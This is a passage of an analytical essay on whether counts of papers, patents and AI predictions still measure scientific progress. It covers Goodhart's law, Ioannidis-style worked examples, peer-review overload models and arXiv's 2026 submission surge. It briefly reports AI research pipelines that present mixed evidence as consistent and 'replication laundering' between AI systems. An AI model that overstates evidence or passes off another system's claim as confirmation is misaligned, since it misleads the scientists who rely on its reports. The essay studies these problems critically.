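# Judging scientific progress by counts when AI mass-produces papers, patents and predictions

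## What the counts stand for and how Goodhart's law applies to them

A progress metric is a number, such as papers per year, that people use as a stand-in for how much science has advanced. Universities count papers when they hire, governments count patents when they compare countries, and companies that build scientific AI count the protein structures and candidate materials that their software proposes. They need a stand-in because nobody can observe scientific progress directly. But AI has made papers, patents and predictions much easier to produce, and their counts can rise for that reason alone.

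An acceleration claim states that science is advancing, or soon will be, some number of times faster than before. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known one in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024. He predicted that AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. That period starts only when "powerful AI" arrives, meaning systems that are smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and run in millions of copies. He reckons that about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and he guesses that AI could raise the rate of those discoveries at least tenfold. He doubts that anyone could get a century of progress in a single year, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and experiments have to follow one another. Since Amodei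 measures progress by major discoveries rather than papers, a chart of rising paper counts is not evidence for his claim, though people will offer it as such.

Other claims do rest on a count. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes Demis Hassabis calling AlphaFold "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. His figure probably comes from multiplying the number of structures by the years of doctoral work each one used to take. It may be a fair description of the labour saved, but it describes progress only if a predicted structure is worth as much as a measured one and the hundred-millionth structure is worth as much as the first.

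### Why the counts were ever usable

Producing a paper used to take a lot of work, because someone with years of training had to do the study and write it up. People therefore mostly didn't pursue results they thought worthless, and the number of trained people limited the number of papers. The paper then had to pass a filter, which is any test an item must pass before it counts. Papers go to referees, patents go to an examiner, and protein structures are checked by laboratory measurement. Filters removed some of the weak items that people made despite the effort.

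Neither had to work very well. If one paper in ten holds a real finding, the paper count is still a usable measure of findings, provided that the ratio is about the same next year. People who use the count can work with a low ratio, but not with one that changes without their noticing.

### Three versions of the law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* traces the later, best-known wording to Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the numbers universities use to judge teaching and research: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Under Campbell's law, which is similar and arguably older, the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions,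 the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

Goodhart's statement is about a correlation that fails when someone tries to use it for control. Campbell adds that the activity itself suffers, so a university that rewards paper counts ends up with worse research as well as a worse measure. From here on, "Goodhart's law" means that a measure stops tracking what it is meant to measure once people are rewarded for raising it.

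Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine someone who cannot see the goal, G, and so keeps whatever scores above some threshold on the metric, M.

In the regressional variant, the simplest, M equals G plus noise, so selecting for high M also selects for high noise. If merit and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, papers that score ten points above average are, on average, only five points better than average. Citation counts are an example, and possibly an extreme one. In the behavioural and brain sciences, *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* reports no meaningful relation between a paper's citations and its statistical reporting errors, the strength of its evidence or its replicability, though the replication data were limited.

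How bad this gets depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works through the same equation and finds only a weak effect when the noise is normally distributed. If the noise instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, rare but gigantic errors fill the top of the ranking, and the correlation with G turns negative among the very highest values of M. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the regressional variant as the easiest to overcome, since a careful user can discount high scores in advance, but this works only if the user knows roughly how the noise is distributed.

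In the extremal variant, selection pushes the metric into a range where the old relation never held. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design limit. The same can happen in science with papers per researcher. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), report that some AI researchers now author or co-author close to 100 papers a year. A hiring committee could learn something about how much work a person did from a count of one to five papers a year, but a count of 100 mostly reflects how that person's group shares out authorship.

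The causal variant starts with an action by the people who use the metric. Suppose a science ministry notices that its best institutes publish the most, so it buys every institute software that drafts manuscripts. Researchers used to write manuscripts because they had findings to report. With the software, the paper count rises whether or not there is anything new to report. Nobody has cheated, and the ministry may have read the old data correctly.

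In the adversarial variant, other people with their own goals respond to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the (possibly apocryphal) story that colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras for the reward. The scientific equivalent is salami publication, in which authors whose careers depend on their paper count divide one study into the smallest parts that journals will accept.

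### Gaming and falling cost

A count is inflated when it rises without a matching rise in what it stood for. Inflation is usually blamed on gaming. *Publication games* gives the standard account, in which once the number of papers becomes a target, researchers change their behaviour to raise that number directly, and the work the target was meant to encourage comes second.

But a count can inflate even when nobody treats it as a target. Suppose a researcher has many minor results she hasn't published. When a write-up takes three months, she publishes only the results worth three months of her time. When an AI system cuts that to two days, she publishes every result worth two days. Her count multiplies and the average value of her papers falls, because the additional papers report the minor results she used to leave unpublished. This can happen even if she is honest, each paper is correct,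 and she doesn't care how long her publication list is.

This isn't strictly Goodhart's law, because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse caused by optimization, and nobody here is optimizing the count. It resembles their extremal variant in one respect, because a different process now generates the items, so the relation between counts and progress that people learned from the old items may not hold for the new ones.

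The distinction matters because a remedy for gaming can leave the effect of easier production untouched. If a university stops rewarding paper counts, it removes the motive for salami slicing, but researchers will still write up results they would once have left unpublished, because doing so now takes less work. Gaming should be concentrated where counts are rewarded and come with practices such as slicing and self-citation, whereas the effect of easier production should begin when the tool arrives and appear even in counts that carry no reward. In practice the two will often be hard to separate, since papers that take less work to produce also make gaming easier. Both problems get worse when checking capacity, the number of items that people, laboratories or software can properly test in a given time, does not grow.

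Making scientific output easier to produce can still be good for science. Amodei lists genome sequencing among the discoveries that drove biology, and its cost has dropped by several orders of magnitude. Biologists gained a great deal from that drop, but it would be odd to say that biology sped up a thousandfold because laboratories could read a thousand times as many genomes. When a count rises because each unit takes less money or effort to produce, science may or may not have progressed, and the count alone isn't enough to tell. Narayanan and Kapoor even see a benefit, because papers may become so easy to produce that institutions have to stop judging people by them.

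### The trouble before AI

The number of papers was already a poor measure of scientific progress well before language models. Fire and Guestrin (2019), in *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics*, analysed more than 120 million papers published up to the end of 2014, though many of their measurements used a cleaner subset of about 22 million. Annual output rose from under 1 million papers in 1980 to over 7 million in 2014. The mean length of a paper fell from 14.4 pages in 1950 to 8.4 in 2014, while the mean number of authors rose from 1.41 in 1900 to 4.51 in 2014. The average number of papers that researchers published in their first ten years rose from 1.55 for those who started in 1950 to 4.05 for those who started in 2000.

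Fire and Guestrin found that marks of quality had inflated too. The number of papers in top-quarter journals more than doubled between 1999 and 2016, when just over half of all journal papers appeared in those journals. The largest number of self-citations in a single paper rose from 10 in 1950 to more than 250 in 2013. Five years after publication, 72.1 percent of papers from 2009 had no citations except from their own authors, though the figure was 25.6 percent for papers with at least five references. The uncited share had been falling, which does not fit a picture of pure decline. But reference lists had grown a lot, and that could explain the fall by itself, since every added reference gives some paper another citation.

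Fire and Guestrin read all this as Goodhart's law at work, though they allow that other causes may have contributed. The data fit their reading but don't prove it. Author lists also grow because experiments grow; the team behind a gravitational-wave detection had more than a thousand members. Fire and Guestrin also cite a 2016 study by Fanelli and Larivière, which followed more than 40,000 researchers and found that, after adjustment for co-authorship, the publication rate per scientist had not risen over the century and had mostly declined. If that is right, much of the growth on individual CVs came from the same paper appearing on more of them, and the world total grew because there were more scientists. Before AI, scientists could share each paper among more co-authors but could not each produce many more papers, a limit that AI drafting removes.

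### The production-progress paradox

Narayanan and Kapoor call the gap between scientific output and progress the "production-progress paradox." By their figures, the number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress "by any available measure" stayed constant or slowed.

Their evidence is of several kinds. Park and colleagues scored papers for disruptiveness, which is high when later papers cite a paper without also citing the works it built on. The share of disruptive papers has fallen steadily, while the number of breakthroughs has stayed about level. Milojević counted the distinct phrases in paper titles, a rough gauge of how many ideas are in circulation, and found that the number stopped growing in the early 2000s. Collison and Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, and the scientists rated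 the early ones about as important as the later ones. Clancy found that 90 percent of the discoveries honoured in 1970 dated from the preceding 20 years, compared with 50 percent in 2015. Bloom and colleagues found that each researcher now contributes less than before to outcomes such as crop yields, life expectancy and the density of computer chips.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that overproduction itself causes the slowdown. A scientist can read only so many papers. As papers multiply, readers fall back on work that is already famous, and an unfamiliar idea struggles to find enough readers to catch on. Authors who expect this choose safer work. Using AI to speed up production would then be like adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. This last point is a forecast, since the evidence for the slowdown mostly predates generative AI and cannot show how AI has affected the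 gap.

The evidence for a slowdown itself comes from disputed measures. Citation habits have changed over the decades, which could lower disruptiveness scores with no change in the science, and by this score AlphaFold is not disruptive. An ageing set of Nobel discoveries may only mean that committees take longer to recognise good work. Someone who distrusts paper counts has little reason to rely on a count of phrases in titles. Narayanan and Kapoor concede most of this, saying that every available measure is a flawed proxy and that the decline relative to papers, people and money is much clearer than any decline in the total. A relative decline doesn't show that science has slowed, because if a growing workforce produces breakthroughs at a steady rate, efficiency falls even though science may be moving as fast as it ever did.

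A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a different complaint, that it discusses systems like the language models of July 2025, while the AI leaders it answers are talking about much more capable future ones. The complaint is fair where the essay answers Amodei's prediction, which covers only the period after those future systems arrive. It does not support anyone who cites rising counts today as evidence of progress.

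Even if the slowdown turns out to be an illusion, there is still a case against measuring progress by the number of papers. It requires only that output can grow enormously without progress growing in proportion. That is hard to deny, since papers increased 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, and hardly anyone thinks science advanced 500 times as fast in 2015 as in 1900.

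## How to separate more output from more findings

A paper count equals the number of ideas researchers try multiplied by the share that pass the publication filter. The number of findings equals that count multiplied by the share of papers that report a real finding.

count = ideas tried × share that passes the filter

findings = count × share that is true and new

AI can increase the number of ideas tried almost without limit, but that count doesn't measure the share that is true and new. Other counts can also be split into the number of attempts and the share that succeed, with a slightly different test of success. A patent has to be valid rather than true, for example, and a proposed crystal has to be one that a laboratory can make.

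### Positive predictive value

Statisticians call the share of positive results that are true the positive predictive value, or PPV. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed how it depends on the hypotheses that a field chooses to test. Let R be the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested. Power is the chance that a study detects a relationship that exists, and the false-positive rate is the chance that it reports one that doesn't (by convention, 0.05). Then

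PPV = (power × R) / (power × R + false-positive rate)

A positive result is more likely true than false only if the study's power, multiplied by the ratio of true to false hypotheses being tested, exceeds the false-positive rate. With power of 0.8 and the usual false-positive rate of 0.05, more than one in 17 tested hypotheses must be true. Ioannidis concluded that in fields that test many relationships with little preselection, only a small share of positive results should be true. In his example, a team tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and about ten have one. With 60 percent power, a variant that barely passes the 0.05 threshold has only about a 0.12 percent chance of being linked to schizophrenia.

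### A worked example

For illustration, a field before AI tests 1,000 hypotheses a year, 20 percent of them true, with statistical power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. The 200 true hypotheses yield 160 positive papers and the 800 false ones yield 40, so the field publishes 200 papers, of which 80 percent are correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV).

With AI, the field tests 10,000 hypotheses, of which 2 percent are true. The 200 true hypotheses still yield 160 papers, but the 9,800 false ones now yield 490. The field publishes 650 papers, 3.25 times as many as before, with the same number of true findings. The share of hypotheses that become papers drops from 20 percent to 6.5 percent, which an editor could easily mistake for the result of stricter standards.

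Now suppose that laboratories can check 200 papers a year without error. Before AI, they could check every paper, and they confirmed 160 findings. If they pick 200 of the 650 new papers at random, they confirm about 49. No true findings have been lost, but scientists can rely on fewer of them because nobody knows which of the unchecked papers are correct.

The example is harsh in assuming that none of the extra 9,000 hypotheses is true, but it is also lenient because it leaves out bias, which Ioannidis models as the fraction of would-be negative results that researchers report as positive. If that fraction is 10 percent, the extra hypotheses raise the count from 280 papers to 1,585, while the number of true papers stays at 164. AI makes it easy to rerun an analysis until it gives a positive result, so the fraction might well grow.

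Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argue that Ioannidis did not prove what his title claims. His calculations depend only on whether a result crossed the 0.05 threshold, so a p-value of 0.001 counts for no more than one of 0.05. Even his smallest bias term weakens the evidence so much that only designs that start with at least a 50 percent chance of being right end above 50 percent. They also reject his claim that findings in crowded fields are less likely to be true, because more studies increase the number of false positives but not their proportion. Ioannidis (2007) replied under the same title that his equations work with any threshold and that his examples range in credibility from 0.1 to 85 percent.

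The worked example doesn't depend on who won that argument, since it doesn't require most findings to be false. But the critique helps interpret it. PPV falls because a smaller proportion of the hypotheses are true, not because there are more of them. A stricter threshold would also fix most of the problem. At 0.005, if power stayed at 0.8, the 10,000 hypotheses would give 209 papers, 160 of them true. Keeping power at 0.8 would take larger studies, though, and AI does not make those cheap when they need patients or reagents.

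### Changing the assumptions

The table varies the example. All of its rows keep the same power, false-positive rate and limit of 200 laboratory checks.

| Assumption | Papers | True papers | PPV | Confirmed findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI: 1,000 ideas, 20% true | 200 | 160 | 80% | 160 |
| With AI: 10,000 ideas, 2% true | 650 | 160 | 25% | 49 |
| 2% true, and a ranking makes laboratories three times as likely to pick a true paper as a false one | 650 | 160 | 25% | 99 |
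| 2% true, and an AI screen keeps 90% of true papers and 10% of false ones | 193 | 144 | 75% | 144 |
| With AI: 10,000 ideas, 10% true | 1,250 | 800 | 64% | 128 |
| With AI: 10,000 ideas, 20% true | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80% | 160 |

An AI system that ranks candidates well recovers much of the loss, but here it can't exceed the old 160 because the pool holds no more true ideas than before. With a richer pool, in which 10 percent of ideas are true, the same ranking would raise confirmed findings from 128 to 168.

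How much an AI checker helps depends on how well it can tell true papers from false ones. Even the good screen in the table rejects 16 true papers. If it let through half of the false papers instead of a tenth, laboratories would confirm only about 74 findings. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) argues that language models cannot reliably judge whether a scientific result is valid, and warns that valid solutions to hard problems are so rare that wrongly rejecting one could mean losing a discovery.

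Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, show that replication raises the PPV of a finding. If researchers repeated all 650 studies in the example with the same power and false-positive rate, 128 true results and about 25 false ones would be positive again, for a PPV of 84 percent. But the laboratories can do fewer than a third of these replications.

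If AI's ideas are as good as human ones, true findings rise tenfold along with the number of papers. Confirmed findings don't rise at all, because laboratories still check 200 papers and still find 160 of them true, so nobody could demonstrate the acceleration. With only 200 checks, confirmed findings can never exceed 200, a quarter more than before AI, however good the ideas get.

### The deflated count

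When the count of papers rises, the number of findings also rises if the share of papers that are true and new falls by a smaller factor than the count grows. In the example, the count grows 3.25 times, so the share, which starts at 80 percent, has to stay above about 25 percent. If it fell to 50 percent, the 650 papers would contain 325 findings, about twice as many as before, while the count of papers more than tripled.

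The deflated count is the raw count multiplied by the share of items that are sound and new. An auditor estimates that share by drawing papers at random and checking whether each result is sound and was not already known. If a quarter of the sampled papers pass, the deflated count for all 650 papers is about 160. Detecting a smaller change requires a larger sample.

Measuring acceleration requires auditing the earlier period as well. If only a quarter of this year's papers hold up, the same share may have held up before. The producer of the papers also shouldn't choose the sample. Even a count deflated for error and repetition doesn't adjust for importance, since it gives a trivial true result the same weight as CRISPR.

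### Why the share of true ideas may fall

The row in which AI's ideas match human ones is the optimistic case, and there is some evidence against it. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites work by Si and colleagues showing that AI-generated ideas lost more of their apparent merit than human ideas did once researchers carried them out, so judging the ideas beforehand would have overrated the AI's.

AI systems may produce false findings partly because they learn from journals, which publish few negative results. In the worked example, the 1,000 hypotheses of the pre-AI year gave 200 positive papers and 800 negative results, 760 of which were correct. Most of those 760 results would be missing from the journals. If a system proposed all 760 of these false hypotheses again, the new studies would produce about 38 false positives.

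Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, calls this kind of distortion the null result gap, defined as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true. For psychology, Chauhan puts the first share at 92 percent and the second at 36 percent, based on an attempt to replicate 100 studies, so the gap is 0.56. The estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are about 0.60 and 0.35. Chauhan acknowledges that these are rough figures from fields with unusually good replication records. Chauhan also counts every failed replication as a false hypothesis, but a replication with 80 percent power misses one true effect in five.

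Chauhan argues that an AI research pipeline widens the gap at three points. Literature search finds positive abstracts more readily than null results, the language model presents mixed evidence as consistent, and an automated reviewer rates confident claims more highly. Chauhan gives these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which multiply to 2.18.

That number is weak evidence, partly because Chauhan took the multipliers from neighbouring research and did not measure them in a working AI scientist. The definition also requires each multiplier to be at least 1, so the index could never show a pipeline correcting the bias, and the conclusion that pipelines amplify it is partly an assumption. Chauhan defines the index as the product of the three multipliers, but for psychology also multiplies by the gap, which gives 1.22. That result can't be a difference between two shares, because such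 a difference cannot exceed 1. Chauhan says the index is not a probability either, so it's unclear what 1.22 measures.

The direction of the effect is better supported. Chauhan cites a test in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers and never mentioned the problem. That model is old and small, and newer ones may do better. In another example, a large multi-laboratory replication found little support for ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. A system that retrieved only the earlier papers would find a coherent body of positive evidence and could propose new treatments based on it without fabricating any evidence. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also lists missing knowledge of failures among the obstacles to autonomous AI research.

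Chauhan's warning about "replication laundering" matters most to anyone counting confirmed findings. One AI system makes a claim and a second cites it as evidence, so the claim appears confirmed although nobody has run a new experiment. Agreement between two systems that learned from the same journals is not independent evidence. Chauhan proposes machine-readable databases of null results, benchmarks that penalise reliance on retracted papers, and a disclosure card stating what literature a system could access.

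Even when an AI system reads a perfect literature, the share of its ideas that are both true and new falls as the easy discoveries run out. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) model a loop in which a system generates candidates, a verifier accepts some, and the system retrains on the accepted ones. Genuine discoveries outnumber errors only under a condition much like Ioannidis's, except that rediscoveries don't count, so R shrinks as the system succeeds. They call the result a contamination trap. If one candidate in 1,000 is valid and new and the rest are invalid, a verifier that accepts every valid candidate and just 1 percent of invalid ones still lets in about ten errors for every discovery.

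Avestimehr and colleagues also show that if the ease of finding valid ideas follows a power law, with a few turning up often and most hardly ever, the number of candidates needed for D discoveries grows as D raised to some exponent above 1. With an exponent of 2, ten times as many candidates yield about 3.2 times as many discoveries. The exponent is unknown, but it seems better to assume by default that discoveries will grow more slowly than candidates.

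### Why speeding up one stage has a limited effect

Any stage of research can be a bottleneck, as checking is when the number of checks is fixed at 200. Blekhman points out that if literature review and hypothesis generation take up 5 percent of a project's time, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5 percent.

People often describe this as a set of stages that multiply. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide knowledge production into stages that AI helps unevenly. The blogger seongokryu, in *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, summarises their model as a product of four productivities (generating questions, generating ideas, designing studies and testing) and infers that the weakest stage holds back the whole. Multiplication alone doesn't explain why speeding up one stage should have a limited effect. A product falls to zero if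 any factor does, but it also rises tenfold whenever one factor rises tenfold, however weak the others are. Multiplication does explain the worked example, in which ten times as many ideas, each a tenth as likely to be true, leave the number of findings unchanged.

A true bottleneck needs stages that can't substitute for one another. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research this way. His main case combines research tasks by a harmonic mean, which the lowest values dominate, as in Amdahl's law for the speed of computer systems. He takes machines and other non-labour inputs to be about a third of research spending. If all of those inputs became infinitely productive, progress would run 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do the work of only half of them, with telescopes, centrifuges and buildings making up the rest, progress would run 1.44 times as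 fast.

If AI were infinitely productive at the tasks it does, taking over a quarter of the research tasks people do now would raise the maximum speedup to 4 times, and taking over 90 percent would raise it to 225 times. A tenfold speedup, which Amodei predicts, would require AI to take over about half of people's current research tasks, however productive it is at the tasks it already does. Jones expects mathematics and software to speed up far more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work.

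How much we can trust these ceilings depends on how strongly the tasks complement each other. Jones relies on estimates from hundreds of fields, and the median estimate is close to the harmonic mean. But those estimates come from teams that differed in their people, not their machines. Jones also argues from experience that computers do in a minute a matrix calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

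Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, find that AlphaFold left the rate at which laboratories determine structures almost unchanged. Basic research on proteins that previously had no known structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to other proteins. They find no sign so far that early drug development has also increased.

Most people expect laboratory testing to be the bottleneck. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that, as the cost of generating another hypothesis approaches zero, the backlog will move to the laboratory unless someone invests heavily in testing. *Scaling Science* (2026) expects insufficiently tested hypotheses to pile up and asks which experiments are worth running first. The worry extends beyond critics of AI, since the full title of Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* includes the words "the new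 validation bottleneck in science".

### What overload does to peer review

So far the filter has stayed the same while more papers arrived, but it may get worse because referees have limited time. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) presents a formal model of how that would happen.

They define verification pressure as the number of claims, times the effort needed to produce decisive evidence for each, divided by the community's capacity to produce such evidence. Reviewers can check everything if the pressure is 1 or less. Above 1, they check a share q, equal to 1 divided by the pressure, and judge the remaining papers by appearances, such as benchmark gains or technical-looking prose. In the worked example, 650 papers and 200 checks give a pressure of 3.25, so q is 31 percent.

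You and colleagues then ask how closely review scores track the true value of papers. Call the variance of the errors in judging by appearance, divided by the variance of true value, the noise ratio. Their formula is

correlation = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × noise ratio)

The formula doesn't match the process the paper describes. In that process, each submission gets either a real check, with probability q, or a judgment by appearance. But the algebra gives every submission a blend of the two, which reduces the errors. If each submission gets one or the other, (1 − q) should appear without the square. With q at 31 percent and a noise ratio of 1, the correlation is then 0.77 rather than 0.82. To guarantee a correlation of 0.9, a conference would have to check 77 percent of its submissions, rather than the 52 percent given by the published formula. The mistake makes overload look milder than it is,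 so correcting it strengthens the argument that reviewers need more capacity.

Their prediction of collapse has weaker support. If the noise ratio is fixed, the correlation declines smoothly and never reaches zero. At a noise ratio of 1, it is still 0.71 even when reviewers check nothing. Scores become worthless only if the noise also grows. You and colleagues suggest that it will, because authors can try many variants and report the best, but they assume the rate of growth.

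In the other half of the model, authors divide their effort between work that would survive a check and work that merely looks good. As checks become rarer, the expected reward for looking good grows. Honest effort stops entirely once that expected reward, (1 − q) times the full reward for appearance, is at least as large as the reward for the first bit of honest work. You et al. call this outcome a "mathematical inevitability" if claims and the ease of faking quality keep growing while capacity stands still. But overload alone isn't enough to cause it. Since q can't fall below zero, the expected reward for looking good never exceeds the full reward. If the first bit of honest work brings more than that, authors keep doing some of it even when nobody checks.

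Their advice doesn't depend on the collapse. They want AI to run the code, repeat the experiment with different random seeds and look for counterexamples, instead of predicting the score a human referee would give. A predicted score adds an opinion but doesn't check the work, and they cite an evaluation in which automatic reviewers were largely insensitive to faulty reasoning. They also recommend random audits of accepted papers, because even a small chance of a thorough check makes it risky for an author to publish a fragile result.

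You and colleagues present no data from any journal or conference. They say their model would be wrong or incomplete if a field kept its scores closely tied to the truth for years despite high pressure and noisy judgments. They think strong habits of informal replication, industrial testing or a strict culture of proof might produce such a field.

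## Judging a rise in the number of papers

If AI is changing how many papers researchers write, the change should show up early on arXiv, a free server where physicists, mathematicians, computer scientists and others post papers before peer review. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month, but submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

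From 2016 to 2024, September submissions grew by about 10 percent a year. At that rate, September 2026 would have brought about 24,700 papers, and the actual number was more than 60 percent higher. The Polish news report *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* (RMF24) gives 26,646 for September 2025, which makes the rise over the last year 51 percent. The Spanish report *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (Xataka) gives 270,685 for the first nine months of 2026, only 30 percent more than in the same months of 2025. Both can be right if growth sped up during the year, as October's record suggests, but the nine-month figure is safer to quote because a single month can mislead.

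### What arXiv's figures measure

Volunteer moderators decide whether to post each submission to arXiv. They check that it is scholarly work of some interest to a field, which is much less than a referee does. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv's rejection rate has risen and that the number of papers held back for a closer look has risen faster. If, for illustration, moderators rejected 5 percent of submissions in 2024 and 15 percent in 2026, a 96 percent rise in submissions would mean only a 76 percent rise in posted papers.

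It isn't always clear which of these a figure refers to. Boboris describes the 40,363 papers as submissions received. The public arXiv chart is headed *Monthly Submissions*, but its total seems to leave out papers that moderators declined. As of March 2026, that total (2,980,812) plus 2,431 articles that arXiv took over from elsewhere equals exactly the number of articles available to read. A figure from a news story is therefore comparable with one from the chart only if both include declined papers or both exclude them.

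arXiv's rules have changed too. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. In the announcement, which SoylentNews reprinted at length, arXiv complained of receiving hundreds of reviews a month, most of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". According to The Decoder, arXiv had never formally accepted either type, but moderators used to let them in at their discretion. The rule removes from arXiv's counts a type of paper that AI had made especially easy to produce. In February 2026 arXiv also began to require an English version of every paper, which may have kept a few authors away. Physics Today reports that arXiv's administrators called the objections to that rule a record.

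Since May 2026 an author who submits unchecked output from a language model risks a year's suspension. Proof can include citations to papers that don't exist, or a note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers, according to CERN Courier. After the suspension, authors may have to get papers through peer review before they can post freely again. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. The ban also catches only authors who are careless. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million medical papers that found one fabricated reference per 277 papers in early 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate of one per 2,828. Even at the higher rate,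 a moderator who looked only for fabricated references would pass nearly every paper.

The October cap counts declined papers towards an author's two a month, but it has a large loophole, because a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it, according to the Insider. Five colleagues who take turns can still submit ten papers a month. This could be one reason submissions rose after the cap began. Another could be that most of the growth comes from people who submit one or two papers a month, whom the cap doesn't affect. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small share of authors for sending in many poor papers. If he is right, the cap may have spared moderators a lot of work even though the total went up.

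These rules mostly lower the counts, so the 2026 figures probably understate the growth in manuscripts written. For the same reason, a fall in 2027 would not show that people had gone back to writing fewer manuscripts, because they might be posting them elsewhere. RMF24 mentions a new site called Hexagon for "pre-preprints", which are AI-generated papers that still need checking.

Even the choice of which date to count papers by can create an apparent surge. Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, searched arXiv for papers in theoretical high-energy physics and found 1,192 for December 2025, up from 780 a year earlier. A commenter pointed out that the search might be dating papers by their latest revision. When Woit counted by original submission date, December's rise shrank from 53 percent to 5 percent, and January's from 73 percent to 13 percent. Counting by latest revision favours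 recent months because revising an old paper moves it into the month of the revision.

### Authors who write with language models

A total can't show whether AI caused the rise. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) comes closer by following individual authors. It covers 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024: about 1.2 million from arXiv, 676,000 from SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) and 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology).

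Kusumegi and colleagues first had to find out who was using a language model, which authors rarely disclose. Castellacci and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1.5 percent of medical manuscripts disclose such help, perhaps because readers who know about it rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore looked for traces in the wording. They took abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. If a later abstract's word choices were close enough to those in the rewrites, they treated the paper as LLM-assisted.

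Kusumegi and colleagues treated the month of an author's first such paper as the month of adoption. They then compared the change in each adopter's output after that month with the change among similar authors who had not adopted. Comparing each author's output with their own earlier output removes the effect of lasting differences between authors, such as talent or a well-funded laboratory. They also excluded the core subfields of AI research, which were growing quickly for other reasons.

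Adopters' output rose by 36.2 percent on arXiv, 52.9 percent on bioRxiv and 59.8 percent on SSRN, relative to the comparison group. The better-known range of 23.7 to 89.3 percent gives the smallest and largest results for subgroups. Kusumegi and colleagues formed these subgroups by guessing from names and affiliations who was a native English speaker. For authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the gain ranged from 23.7 percent on arXiv to 46.2 percent on SSRN. For authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, it was 43.0 percent on arXiv, 88.9 percent on SSRN and 89.3 percent on bioRxiv. One would expect this pattern if the models mainly saved people the work of writing in a second language.

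The weakest part of the method is how it dates adoption. It can detect adoption only when an author posts a paper, so an author who posts five papers in a year has five chances of being flagged, rightly or wrongly. The recorded date will therefore tend to land in a productive spell, and output might look higher from then on even if the model had no effect. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Their method also uses only abstracts, can't identify which co-author used the model, and almost certainly misses people who edit its text heavily. The estimated gain varied with the detection method and threshold but stayed positive in every case tested.

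Even if accurate, these gains are too small to explain arXiv's recent growth. If every arXiv author had adopted a language model and produced 36.2 percent more papers, submissions would have risen by about that much, but they nearly doubled between September 2024 and September 2026. Either later models raise output much more than those of 2023 and early 2024 did, or something else has also been adding papers.

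### Polished writing and weak papers

Kusumegi and colleagues also asked whether good writing is still a sign of good research. They measured writing complexity with the Flesch score, which combines sentence length with syllables per word. Their proxy for quality was whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

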